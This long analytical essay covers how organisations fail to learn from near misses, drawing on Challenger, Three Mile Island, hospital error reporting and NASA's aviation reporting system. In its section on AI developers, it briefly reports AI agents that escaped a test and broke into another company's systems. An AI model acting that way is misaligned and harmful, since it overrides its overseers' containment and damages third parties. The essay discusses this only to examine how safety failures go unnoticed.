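Expertise seems to do little to stop people finding near misses reassuring. Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, a summary of research from 2011, reports that both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after near misses involving floods or hurricanes. In *interpreting near misses*, AIHA, an American association for workplace health specialists, calls the research "unequivocal" that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming.

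Near misses may affect real decisions less than experiments suggest. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which then struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the wasted journey played only a minor role in their decisions about leaving, according to a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter that Dillon describes. Most of the experiments used hypothetical scenarios, in which a participant who guesses wrong loses at most a small payoff.

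The best evidence from real organisations comes from airlines. Georgetown University's McDonough School of Business describes a study in which Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley used American data from 1990 to 2007 to examine whether airlines become safer after near misses. They found that airlines improved after their own accidents, other companies' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that carried no clear warning of serious danger. This fits the laboratory results well, though such records cannot show what anyone at the airlines was thinking.

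When colleagues discuss a near miss, some will be alarmed by it and others relieved. Dillon points out that nobody yet knows which interpretation prevails in these discussions.

### The shuttle's O-rings

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed how NASA came to launch it. She used the term *normalisation of deviance* for the process in which people repeatedly depart from a safety standard without disaster and eventually regard the departure as normal.

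The shuttle's two solid rocket boosters came in segments. At each joint between segments, two rubber rings called O-rings kept the burning gas inside, the secondary ring serving as a backup for the primary. The designers did not expect gas to damage either ring. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that the gas had eroded a primary ring.

The engineers noticed this mismatch and investigated it, so inattention alone does not explain the trouble at NASA. In December 1982 NASA classed the O-rings as "Criticality 1", which, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, meant that they had no backup and their failure could kill the crew. O-rings eroded again on a flight in February 1984. NASA concluded in a problem record that the erosion was no reason to delay further launches. The record gave 0.090 inches as the deepest erosion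 possible and cited a laboratory test in which a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches removed.

Engineers who had once expected no erosion now expected some, up to a limit. A flight in April 1985 exceeded that limit when the primary ring in one of the nozzle joints failed and gas eroded the secondary ring behind it. In July NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone had dealt with the problem. The booster project manager then waived it for seven flights in a row, the last of which was *Challenger*'s.

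Vaughan describes a repeating cycle in which engineers found a sign of danger, officials acknowledged that the risk had risen, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When it returned safely, everyone came to expect the damage that had started the cycle, and only something worse would start it again.

When what happens doesn't match what people expected, they can change what they do, which here would have meant redesigning the joint or grounding the shuttle, or they can change what they expect. Changing the expectation is often right, since engineers' first predictions about a new machine are bound to be wrong in places. But the same result then stops being surprising, so a later engineer who finds a ring eroded by 0.05 inches will look up the limit and see nothing wrong.

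The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, thought NASA had mistaken partial damage for a safety margin. At one point erosion had reached a third of the depth of the cut that made a ring fail in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman compared this to a bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under a load the bridge was built to carry, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

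On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued for a delay because the forecast was below freezing and cold rubber might not seal. Managers overruled them. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) retell Vaughan's account in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* and stress that the burden of proof had reversed. Engineers originally had to show that a launch was safe, but now those who wanted to wait had to show that it was unsafe, and 24 safe flights counted against them.

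Vaughan insists that the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident was harsher. It concluded that managers at NASA and Thiokol at first did not see that the joint was faulty, did not fix it once they knew, and eventually accepted the danger as a normal risk of flying. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the centre responsible for the boosters, summarises the verdict as saying that the accident was predictable and that managers knew or should have known this.

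Who is right matters in practice. If managers knew the danger and gambled, punishing gamblers might prevent the next accident. If they had honestly stopped seeing the danger, the threat of punishment would have changed little, because they did not think they were gambling. The repeated written reviews support Vaughan's account, since people who are hiding a gamble seldom document it flight by flight. However, managers did not tell senior shuttle officials how serious the problem was, which is harder to explain as an honest change in expectations.

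### How much does survival prove?

NASA's managers had a point, in that every safe flight was some evidence that the shuttle was safe. Feynman's own figures make it possible to work out how much. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The probability of 24 safe flights in a row is

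- 0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79 if the engineers were right
- 0.99999²⁴ ≈ 0.9998 if the managers were right

The flight record therefore favoured the managers' figure by only about 1.27 to 1. Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely should have been 56% confident in the managers' figure after seeing the record. NASA would have needed about 230 safe flights for the record to favour that figure by 10 to 1.

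Even this is generous, because it counts every flight that landed as a plain success and leaves out the damage that engineers found afterwards. Past flights are also evidence only about conditions like their own. The coldest previous launch was at about 53°F (12°C), and the forecast for *Challenger* was below freezing.

The objection is correct, but it applies much less to NASA than to an airline that has made a million similar flights. For such an airline, a long run without accidents is good evidence of safety, and demanding an inquiry after every small oddity would be unreasonable.

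### Seeing the warning in hindsight

Warnings are easy to find once you know which part failed. *Hindsight bias* is people's tendency to overestimate, after an event, how foreseeable it was. The shuttle had many other parts that could destroy it, and engineers were following problems with several of them. An investigator who works backwards from a burnt joint will find a clear trail of memos about O-rings, but might find an equally ominous trail for a part that never failed.

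Barkett and colleagues observe that operators at Three Mile Island had grown used to dealing with routine anomalies informally, partly because no plant can keep treating every anomaly as a potential crisis. An organisation that investigated everything would soon exhaust its staff's patience, and they would start to treat the investigations as routine too.

The evidence about cold weather was also less clear at the time than it looks now. Engineers knew that gas had leaked past the rings on the coldest flight, but it had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. The people arguing that night considered only the damaged flights, which showed no obvious pattern. Much of the information was in the undamaged flights, which the Presidential Commission later included. It found that only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above had shown heat damage or leakage at the O-rings, while every launch in colder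 air had.

Some warnings were on record before the accident, though, so they cannot be products of hindsight. NASA had imposed the launch constraint half a year earlier, and the Thiokol engineers asked for a delay the evening before. Records like these are the fairest evidence that an organisation had a warning, because the people who wrote them did not know what would happen.

The hindsight objection is therefore a good reason to set limits in advance. If engineers write down before a flight how much damage would make them stop, nobody can later accuse them of inventing the warning, and they will find it harder to dismiss one themselves. NASA had a limit but changed it or set it aside whenever it would have stopped a flight, so organisations also need to settle who may change a limit and on what evidence.

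### Normalisation of deviance at AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that the same process is under way at AI developers. They take four mechanisms from research on earlier disasters. *Production pressure* makes safety work look like an obstacle. *False assurance from prior success* leads people to take the absence of a disaster as proof of safety. *Structural secrecy* means the ordinary division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, without anyone meaning to hide anything. *Erosion of independent oversight* occurs when regulators come to rely on the companies they regulate, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did when Boeing employees carried out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX.

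The case for each mechanism at AI developers is part evidence and part analogy:

| Mechanism | What Barkett and colleagues can point to | What they infer from earlier disasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Production pressure | Developers compete commercially, and governments treat AI as a matter of national security | People who urge caution now carry the burden of proof, as at NASA |
| False assurance | Models have done well on benchmarks and still shown worrying behaviour that the benchmarks missed | Each release without a catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for |
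| Structural secrecy | Safety researchers have resigned and publicly complained that products came first | Safety findings fail to reach or sway those who decide on releases |
| Erosion of oversight | Developers write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies and tests | Self-certification will fail as it did at Boeing |

The middle column is mostly well supported, but none of it shows normalisation of deviance. That would take a document like the 1984 O-ring record, showing that staff at a developer noticed an anomaly, decided it was tolerable, and from then on expected it. Barkett and colleagues have no such document. They cite four works for the claim about the burden of proof, but three of these date from 2018 or earlier and discuss AI races in general. Those works may give good reasons to expect the problem, but they cannot show that it happened at today's developers.

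The paper also mentions OpenAI's report on AI agents that escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The escape shows that safeguards failed, but Barkett and colleagues do not examine whether OpenAI's staff had already come to accept smaller escapes.

"Erosion" is an odd word for the fourth mechanism when it is applied to AI. Aviation had decades of independent oversight to lose, but Barkett and colleagues call the governance of AI embryonic, which suggests that strong oversight has yet to exist. They also claim that mechanisms which appeared singly in earlier disasters now appear together, although their own account of *Challenger* includes both production pressure and false assurance.

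Barkett and colleagues' cases, *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, are all disasters. Because they include no organisations that faced the same pressures without suffering a disaster, they cannot show how dangerous the four mechanisms are. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the cases show how the process works, not how often it ends in failure. However, they cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of the process in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, and a process that common must often stop short of catastrophe.

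The paper is most useful in describing how AI development differs from spaceflight. An engineer can take out an O-ring and measure the erosion in thousandths of an inch, but a developer whose model behaves strangely in a test may not be able to tell whether the behaviour is an anomaly. A young industry also has no mature standard to depart from, so whatever the leading companies do tends to become the standard. NASA's engineers began with a design that ruled out erosion, so they could be surprised when they found it. A developer that never wrote down how its model should behave is unlikely to be surprised by anything short of harm.

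Barkett and colleagues concede that they have no "smoking gun" and that everything they describe might equally show organisations learning under difficult conditions. They propose distinguishing learning from the normalisation of deviance by comparing successive versions of the safety policies that developers publish. If developers are learning, their revisions should follow new information about safety and tighten or refine the thresholds for taking extra precautions. If they are normalising deviance, the revisions should follow competitors' moves and the language should become more permissive.

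This test does not require access to a company's internal records, but Barkett and colleagues leave it to others. It would also need some care. When NASA accepted erosion of up to 0.090 inches, it relied on an analysis and a laboratory result, both of which were new information about safety, so the decision would have looked like learning if judged by timing alone.

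## Insight that leads to no action

Even when someone notices a near miss and works out what it means, the organisation may carry on as before. One of the clearest cases began in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, the Ohio nuclear plant whose emergency feedwater pumps failed a test three months later.

### The warning before Three Mile Island

Reactors like the one at Davis-Besse keep their cooling water under high pressure so it doesn't boil. A tank called the pressurizer maintains the pressure with a cushion of steam above the water, and a relief valve at the top lets steam out if the pressure gets too high. In September 1977 the valve at Davis-Besse opened and failed to close. The pressure fell, and water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil. The bubbles took up room and pushed water into the pressurizer, so its gauge showed plenty of water while the circuit was losing it.

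Emergency pumps had started automatically to replace the lost water. The operators saw the high level, concluded that the system had recovered, and stopped the pumps. About 20 to 30 minutes later the level collapsed and they had to start pumping again. They also closed a second valve behind the stuck one, which ended the leak after about 20 minutes. The plant was running at only 9% of full power, and the incident had no serious consequences.

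Bert Dunn managed the group that analysed emergency cooling at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor. On 9 February 1978 he wrote to the company's licensing manager and copied in ten other people. Dunn (1978), in *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, called it fortunate that the plant had been at very low power with almost new fuel, which gives off less heat after a shutdown. If the plant had been at full power, he thought it "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the water would have fallen below the top of the core, possibly damaging the fuel.

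Dunn blamed the instructions and not the operators. His company had not told them enough about recovering from a leak, so he proposed a rule under which they could stop the high-pressure pumps in only two situations:

- The low-pressure pumps have taken over, are delivering more water than the high-pressure ones could, and have done so steadily for ten minutes.
- The pressure is back to normal and the water is no hotter than normal, so it cannot be boiling.

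A high level in the pressurizer would no longer be reason enough.

Babcock & Wilcox did not send this advice to the companies that ran its reactors. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, both the manufacturer and the NRC had investigated the Davis-Besse event. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, worked out how the level could rise while the pressure fell. His analysis reached the manufacturer, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee, but none of them alerted the plants.

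On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators believed it had closed. They had learned to keep the pressurizer from filling, so when its level rose they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak went on for over two hours, and much of the core was uncovered for long periods. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut the flow. Under Dunn's rule, they would have left the pumps running, because the pressure was far below normal.

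In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a writer who already knew about the 1977 event at Davis-Besse recalls the television coverage of Three Mile Island. The writer had a "gut-wrenching" reaction on realising that the valve had stuck, and could not believe that the plant's staff did not know about the earlier event.

Hindsight bias is less of a worry here than usual, since Dunn's memo predates the accident by 13 months and describes almost exactly what went wrong. Engineers at a reactor manufacturer presumably write many memos about serious matters, and it would help to know how many of the others came to nothing. But the failure to act on this one is hard to excuse, because Babcock & Wilcox knew that relief valves stuck open and knew from Davis-Besse what operators might do when one did. Valves had stuck open at its plants nine times before Three Mile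 Island, and the company neither told its customers about these failures nor stressed them in its own training.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported that Dunn's warning "fell between the cracks". The memo's wording may have contributed to this. Dunn recommended that "operating procedures be written" but named nobody to write them and set no date. The memo had eleven recipients, any of whom could have assumed that someone else was responsible.

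### Reports that get no answer

Hospitals lose insights in much the same way. Jeffs and colleagues (2012), in *Learning from near misses*, interviewed 16 clinicians and 8 administrators at a large teaching hospital in Canada and found three typical responses to a near miss:

| Response | What happens | Why, according to the interviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Doing a quick fix" | A clinician corrects the error and takes it no further | Harmless near misses are everywhere, and people are afraid to report them |
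| "Going into a black hole" | Someone reports the near miss and hears nothing back | Managers concentrate on daily operations and on events that hurt patients |
| "Closing off the Swiss-cheese holes" | The report leads the organisation to correct the problem | Managers think that the event could have done substantial harm and that they can prevent another |

People who work in safety often picture safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

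The quick fix was the most common response, although 24 interviews at one hospital are better evidence of what kinds of response exist than of how often each occurs. The interviewees said managers act when they believe an event was dangerous and preventable. Dunn's memo made both points in plain language and nobody acted on it, so a convincing report is not always enough.

Leaving reports unanswered probably does further damage later. A nurse who spends twenty minutes on a form and never hears about it again may not fill in the next one. Managers then see fewer reports of near misses and have even less reason to attend to them.

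### Fear of blame

Dunn signed his warning and sent it to eleven people, so he does not seem to have feared the consequences. Nurses have more to fear, because they would often be reporting their own errors.

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, a researcher at Harvard, set out to show that well-led hospital units make fewer drug errors. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 paper, reports that she found the reverse. She studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, medical investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Meanwhile, Edmondson surveyed the staff about their units and managers.

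The units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors. The rank correlation was 0.74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

Edmondson thought it more likely that good managers make nurses willing to talk about errors than that they make nurses careless. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, spent time in each of the eight units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the ranking by errors, although one unit was clearly out of place. Edmondson also separated the errors by how they were discovered. Errors known only because somebody volunteered them had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching, compared with 0.31 for errors that chart review also found. This is what one would expect if the units differed mainly in candour, but with only eight units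 the gap could be due to chance.

She could not tell how many errors the units made, because undetected errors do not appear in the data. The well-led units may have made fewer errors than the others, or as many, or more. A hospital director who ranked these units by detected errors might well have sent help to the wrong ones.

According to Harvard Magazine, nurse managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and one nurse there who had made a mistake said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old". In the open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. Units in the same hospital could have opposite climates, so a hospital's official policy on reporting is a poor guide to what happens on a particular ward.

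Edmondson later named the idea and tested it outside hospitals. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defined *psychological safety* as a shared belief that "the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking", such as admitting a mistake or asking for help. The term does not imply lax standards or a close-knit team, whose members may be reluctant to disagree.

A study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company collected ratings from team members and from outsiders who dealt with the teams. Psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation in how much teams sought feedback, discussed errors and experimented, based on members' ratings, and 35% based on outsiders' ratings. The lower figure is probably fairer, because people who like their team may rate everything about it highly. Customers also rated the performance of teams that did more of these things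 higher. These are correlations, and some teams may feel safe because they are doing well.

Her interviews give a better idea of what changes. A woman on a production team said that when the next workers down the line complained about drips on a part, her team used to look for something those workers had done wrong. Now her team thanked them and removed the drips. A member of another team, which produced brochures, complained that the leader "doesn't want to know if things aren't going well".

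Edmondson's data also help show whether people keep quiet out of fear or because they think speaking up is useless. She measured each team's confidence in its own ability alongside its psychological safety. Once she allowed for safety, confidence made no difference to learning as rated by team members, but it made some difference to learning as rated by outsiders. Fear therefore looks like the bigger obstacle, but the test covers only confidence in the team itself, so it cannot show how much it matters that managers higher up never reply.

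### Defensive routines and hierarchy

People also withhold bad news out of tact or to avoid an awkward meeting. Argyris used the term *defensive routines* for organisational habits that protect people from embarrassment or threat and so keep the organisation from learning. In *Action science and organizational learning* (1995), he argued that people create these routines unintentionally, by following personal theories of action that they take for granted.

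In an earlier paper he described the theory he met most often, which is to keep control, win and not lose, and suppress feelings. Someone who acts on it will not tell a colleague that the colleague's project is failing, or admit to holding back, since that would be just as awkward. Both the failing project and the silence about it become undiscussable.

According to Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, organisations mostly correct errors that people know about and that cause little embarrassment. They also correct embarrassing errors if hiding them would be worse. By this rule, near misses would be less likely to be corrected than accidents, because they are easier to hide when there is no wreck or injured patient to explain.

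Hierarchy makes the problem worse, and Argyris's explanation of how is more interesting than the usual complaint about arrogant bosses:

1. Senior managers cannot follow every detail, so they rely on summary figures.
2. The figures leave out the circumstances, so people lower down sometimes get blamed for things they could not help.
3. To protect themselves, they withhold information or doctor it, and keep files "just in case" a superior asks.
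4. The managers, now worse informed, impose tighter checks, which give people more reason to hide things.

Argyris helped the top managers of a large newspaper install a new structure and financial reporting system, which they hoped would end the rivalry between them. A year later some simple errors had disappeared, but the difficult ones remained and the new system hid them.

A safety department can make the same mistake if it responds to a shortage of reports with a stricter order to report. At Three Mile Island, a control room operator complained to his superiors about problems with the control room after an incident in April 1978, but the commission found that the utility did nothing about them. Senior people may also be worse at admitting fault. Psych Safety's *Failing to Learn and Learning to Fail (Intelligently)*, which summarises a 2005 article by Mark Cannon and Edmondson, mentions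 Sydney Finkelstein's research on major corporate failures, in which senior executives were more inclined than junior staff to blame outside causes.

Cannon and Edmondson apply Argyris's ideas to the conference call on the night before the *Challenger* launch. The engineers who wanted a delay had relevant data but made abstract assertions. One said it was "away from goodness" to recommend anything but a delay. Neither side asked the other the sincere questions that might have brought the data out, and the discussion polarised. The engineers spoke up, but their managers still didn't learn what they knew, so speaking up is not all that matters.

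Argyris's account is plausible but hard to test. He wrote that his model matched every organisation he and Schön had studied, mostly by working closely with the people in them, and an outsider cannot easily say what an organisation without defensive routines would look like. He also had no proven cure, and he ended his 1982 paper by saying that the research needed for workable recommendations had not yet been done.

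### How aviation collects near misses

Reporting systems try to remove some of these obstacles by changing who receives a report and what happens to the person who files it. The best-known example is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which was created because of a near miss that too few people heard about.

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly cleared the mountaintop. United told its own pilots and may have learned from the near miss. As NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains, there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, so the lesson never reached TWA.

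The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted a national reporting system but also had the power to fine pilots and suspend their licences. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the agency as recognising that this enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. The FAA therefore paid NASA, which does not penalise people in aviation, to receive the reports. The system opened in April 1976, and anyone involved in aviation can use it, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

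NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens to a report:

1. Two analysts read it within five working days. They are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.
2. If it describes a continuing hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to whoever is able to fix it.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details.
4. Staff remove everything that identifies the reporter and return the top strip of the form, with the name and a date stamp, as proof that the report arrived.
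5. The most useful reports go into a public database, and staff destroy the originals.

The returned strip can protect a pilot from punishment. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will impose no fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have sent the report to NASA within ten days, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.

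Reporters also get some feedback. The strip shows that NASA received their report, and a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, prints extracts from reports. They do not get a personal reply about what changed, which would be hard to send because the system destroys their names.

NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, so a report can still lead to no action after NASA passes it on. Some alerts do bring a response. After one in 2023 about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. Another led the FAA to find that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and to arrange a correction. By April 2026 NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. This ratio understates how useful the reports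 are, because several people often report the same event and researchers use the database to study recurring problems. NASA credits the system with contributing to changes such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activity at critical stages of a flight, but acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

### What a rising count means

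In its early days ASRS received about 400 reports a month. In 2023 it received 8,841 a month, roughly 22 times as many, and nobody thinks that flying had become 22 times as dangerous. A count of reports depends on several things at once:

reports = amount of activity × near misses per unit of activity × share that people report

Suppose a ward has 200 near misses a year and its staff report 5% of them, which makes 10 reports. Then a new manager arrives whom the nurses trust. Near misses fall to 120 and staff now report 40% of them, which makes 48 reports. But reports would also have risen to 48 if near misses had risen to 960 and staff had gone on reporting 5%, so a director cannot tell from the number of reports alone whether to congratulate the manager or investigate her.

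Falling counts are just as ambiguous. ASRS reports dropped by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's aviation. Smaller falls have no such obvious explanation. AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025) reported that submissions to a safety programme for American charter operators fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. Perhaps the crews made fewer mistakes, flew less or lost interest in reporting.

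The mix of reports can mislead too. Of the 8,846 reports that ASRS received in February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% and mechanics 3%. This doesn't necessarily mean that maintenance goes wrong much less often than flying. The number of people in each job differs, and pilots who have strayed from an assigned altitude have a strong reason to report it if they know a controller may have seen them, because NASA returns a dated strip as proof that they reported.

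Researchers do not all interpret the number of reported errors in the same way. Vogus and Sutcliffe studied 78 hospital nursing units in 2007 and used reported medication errors to measure the benefits of good safety practices. This makes sense only if fewer reports mean fewer errors. Edmondson's result is a reason to doubt that, at least where people choose what to report.

Counts of near-miss reports are still worth keeping because, if the reports are honest, they give a minimum for the true number of near misses once duplicates are removed. To find out whether danger is rising or falling, though, an organisation also needs a measure that does not depend on people's willingness to report, such as a review of randomly chosen patient charts or the data that aircraft record automatically. If reports rise while that measure stays level, people are probably becoming more willing to report.

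Targets make counts of near-miss reports unreliable. If a manager's bonus depends on a low count, staff will learn not to report near misses, and if it depends on a high count, they will report trivial events.

### Does confidential reporting let people off?

Critics of confidential reporting object that it protects professionals to the detriment of the public. A pilot who descends into another aircraft's path may have endangered hundreds of people. If he avoids a suspension by sending NASA a form within ten days, his passengers might reasonably ask what the rule was for. Critics also argue that confidentiality weakens deterrence and may keep an employer from noticing that the same person appears in many reports.

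The usual reply is *just culture*, the principle that an organisation should not punish honest mistakes but should still punish recklessness and deliberate wrongdoing. The conditions on the FAA's immunity follow this principle, so a pilot who flies drunk or flies low over a friend's house for fun gets no protection.

How much accountability the public gives up also depends on the type of protection. The public loses fairly little through confidentiality, because without it the regulator would never have heard about many of these events and could not have punished anyone for them. It loses more through immunity, which applies when the FAA finds out about a violation by some other route and gives up a penalty it could have imposed. In return, the agency gets an account of what the pilot saw and thought, which no radar recording contains. That exchange seems worthwhile for a single slip, and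 the five-year condition limits immunity for pilots who keep making them.

Deciding what counts as deliberate is harder. When everyone in a crew room has taken the same shortcut for years, each person takes it on purpose, but nobody regards it as reckless. The FAA's immunity covers only inadvertent violations, so although NASA keeps the report confidential, someone who reports the shortcut has no immunity if the FAA learns of it some other way. People therefore have the least incentive to report the kind of departure from procedure that normalisation of deviance produces.

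The objection is also mainly about holding frontline staff accountable. Companies have reasons to leave problems unrecorded too, including the fear that an incident log will become evidence in court, and giving pilots immunity does not remove those reasons. Punishing the Davis-Besse operators in 1977 would not have helped the operators at Three Mile Island, who needed the new instructions. After the accident, investigators spent a month in late 1979 examining whether the manufacturer had broken the federal rule on reporting safety defects (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21*). A company can establish accountability much earlier, without threatening anyone who reports a problem, by making one named manager responsible for each warning and requiring a written decision by a fixed date.

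## Action that leaves the organisation unchanged

People can act well on an insight while their organisation carries on as before. Argyris and Schön give the example of the Sidewinder, a heat-seeking missile for fighter aircraft. In *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?* they say that a man named McLain built the first prototype secretly and without authorisation in the 1950s, in a shed at a naval research station at Indio, California.

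The inventor was in fact William B. McLean, a physicist at the Naval Ordnance Test Station at China Lake, in the Mojave Desert. The project was not much of a secret at the station either. The Navy wanted missiles guided by radar, which works through cloud, but McLean thought a simple infrared seeker would do better. According to Invention & Technology's *Sidewinder* (1989), which a member of the project co-wrote, he put a proposal to the station's managers in 1949. For two years, the station's discretionary money and Navy funds for fuzes paid for the work, under the name "Local Fuze Project 602". The excuse was that a device for steering a missile closer to its target is a sort of fuze.

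Kistler and Glen (1990) report in *Notable Achievements of the Naval Weapons Center* that some people doubt the stories about McLean building the seeker in his garage, though staff remembered seeing one there. Officials in Washington were harder to persuade. In the memoir *William B. McLean*, Pickering (1985), a member of the station's advisory board, writes that it is little exaggeration to say McLean built the missile "in spite of the Navy".

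The project became organisational at different times for the test station and the Navy. For the station, it was probably around 1949, when managers let McLean spend the station's money on it. For the Navy, Argyris and Schön's test is that the organisation discovers the project, publicly legitimises it and formally adopts it. The Navy met that test in 1951, when Admiral William Parsons of the Bureau of Ordnance visited China Lake and announced that the Navy would pursue the weapon. Even then, fighter squadrons did nothing differently until the missile entered service in 1956. If Parsons had been unimpressed, the idea might have stayed in the Navy's laboratory and never become a heat-seeking missile.

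A safety measure can also remove a hazard in one place and leave the rest of the organisation unchanged. A machinist who nearly loses a finger may make an excellent guard for his own lathe, but the other twelve lathes in the workshop are still as dangerous as before.

### How a workaround hides the problem

Nurses improvise remedies many times a day. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) draws on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses in nine hospitals, most of which were chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. The nurses encountered 194 failures. Of these, 28 were errors, such as forgetting a patient's medication for an entire shift. The other 166 were "problems", in which something a nurse needed was missing, late or broken, or something was in her way.

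Tucker and Edmondson call it *first-order problem solving* when a worker finishes the task but leaves the cause of the problem alone. In *second-order problem solving*, the worker also does something about the cause. Tucker and Edmondson counted a response as second-order even if the nurse merely told someone who could look into the problem, yet only 7% of the nurses' responses met this criterion.

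One night a nurse on a cancer ward ran out of clean linen and took several sets from another unit. This helped her patients quickly, but it hid the shortage from everyone who could have prevented the next one. The people who stock the linen did not hear that they had sent too little. The other unit may have run short later without knowing why, and a manager walking round in the morning would have seen clean beds and no sign of the shortage.

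More skilful nurses hide failures better, because they can deal with problems that a less resourceful nurse would have to ring a supervisor about. Harvard Gazette (2002) reports that the most experienced nurses were especially good at dealing with such problems and went back to their patients feeling satisfied. When nurses did need help, they tended to ask people they were friendly with instead of the people best placed to correct the fault.

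The 166 problems in 239 hours equal five to six per nurse in an eight-hour shift. If nurses raise 7% of them, a manager hears about one problem from each nurse every two or three shifts. She could easily conclude that the ward runs smoothly, even though its nurses lose an average of 33 minutes a shift to failures that the hospital could have removed.

Most of these problems, such as missing sheets, endangered nobody and so were not near misses, but the same habits apply to more serious failures. Tucker and Edmondson also saw ordinary meals arrive for diabetic patients. At one hospital, the security tags on newborn babies kept falling off, and nurses repeatedly searched the nursery for them. A nurse who swaps the meal without telling the kitchen protects that patient, but the kitchen can still make the same mistake with the next one.

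Of ten nurses whom the researchers watched for a whole shift, nine stayed late without pay, for an average of 45 minutes, so laziness does not explain their behaviour. Tucker and Edmondson blame three things that hospitals usually regard as strengths: nurses take personal responsibility for whatever goes wrong, units have no spare staff, and units run without much help from managers. One nurse said her manager would answer "Solve it yourself" if she brought up a small problem.

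### Weak and strong corrective actions

Serious events usually get more attention than everyday problems such as missing linen. Hospitals investigate them using *root cause analysis*, in which a small team reconstructs what happened, looks for the underlying causes and proposes remedies. These investigations are designed as second-order problem solving, but the remedies are often weak.

Safety specialists rank remedies by how much they depend on people continuing to do the right thing. One widely used ranking is the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Action Hierarchy Tool*, which is based on work at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Suppose a nurse picks up a vial of a concentrated drug, which can kill if given undiluted, instead of the harmless salt solution next to it. A colleague happens to look over and stops her. The hospital could respond in several ways:

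| Strength | Possible action | What protects the next patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker | Remind staff to read labels, retrain them, add a warning sticker or require a second nurse to check | Somebody remembers and pays attention every time, including at 4 a.m. |
| Intermediate | Buy the two products in vials that look and feel different | The nurse notices the difference, which is now hard to miss |
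| Stronger | Remove the concentrate from wards and have the pharmacy send the drug ready diluted | There is no concentrate on the ward to pick up |

In Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, the material is 302 analyses that one large American teaching hospital carried out between 2001 and 2008. Only 106 of them proposed any remedy. Training made up 20% of the remedies, changes to a process 19.6%, and telling staff again about an existing policy 15.2%. Changes to the physical environment made up 4.8%. (The abstract gives a total of 731 remedies, but the percentages fit the 499 in the paper's detailed count.)

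The hospital investigated 25 cases in which surgeons had left an object inside a patient. After one case, involving a sponge, the investigating team wrote that "our counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence". The team put the event down to human error and, instead of changing the policy, proposed to re-emphasise it at staff meetings.

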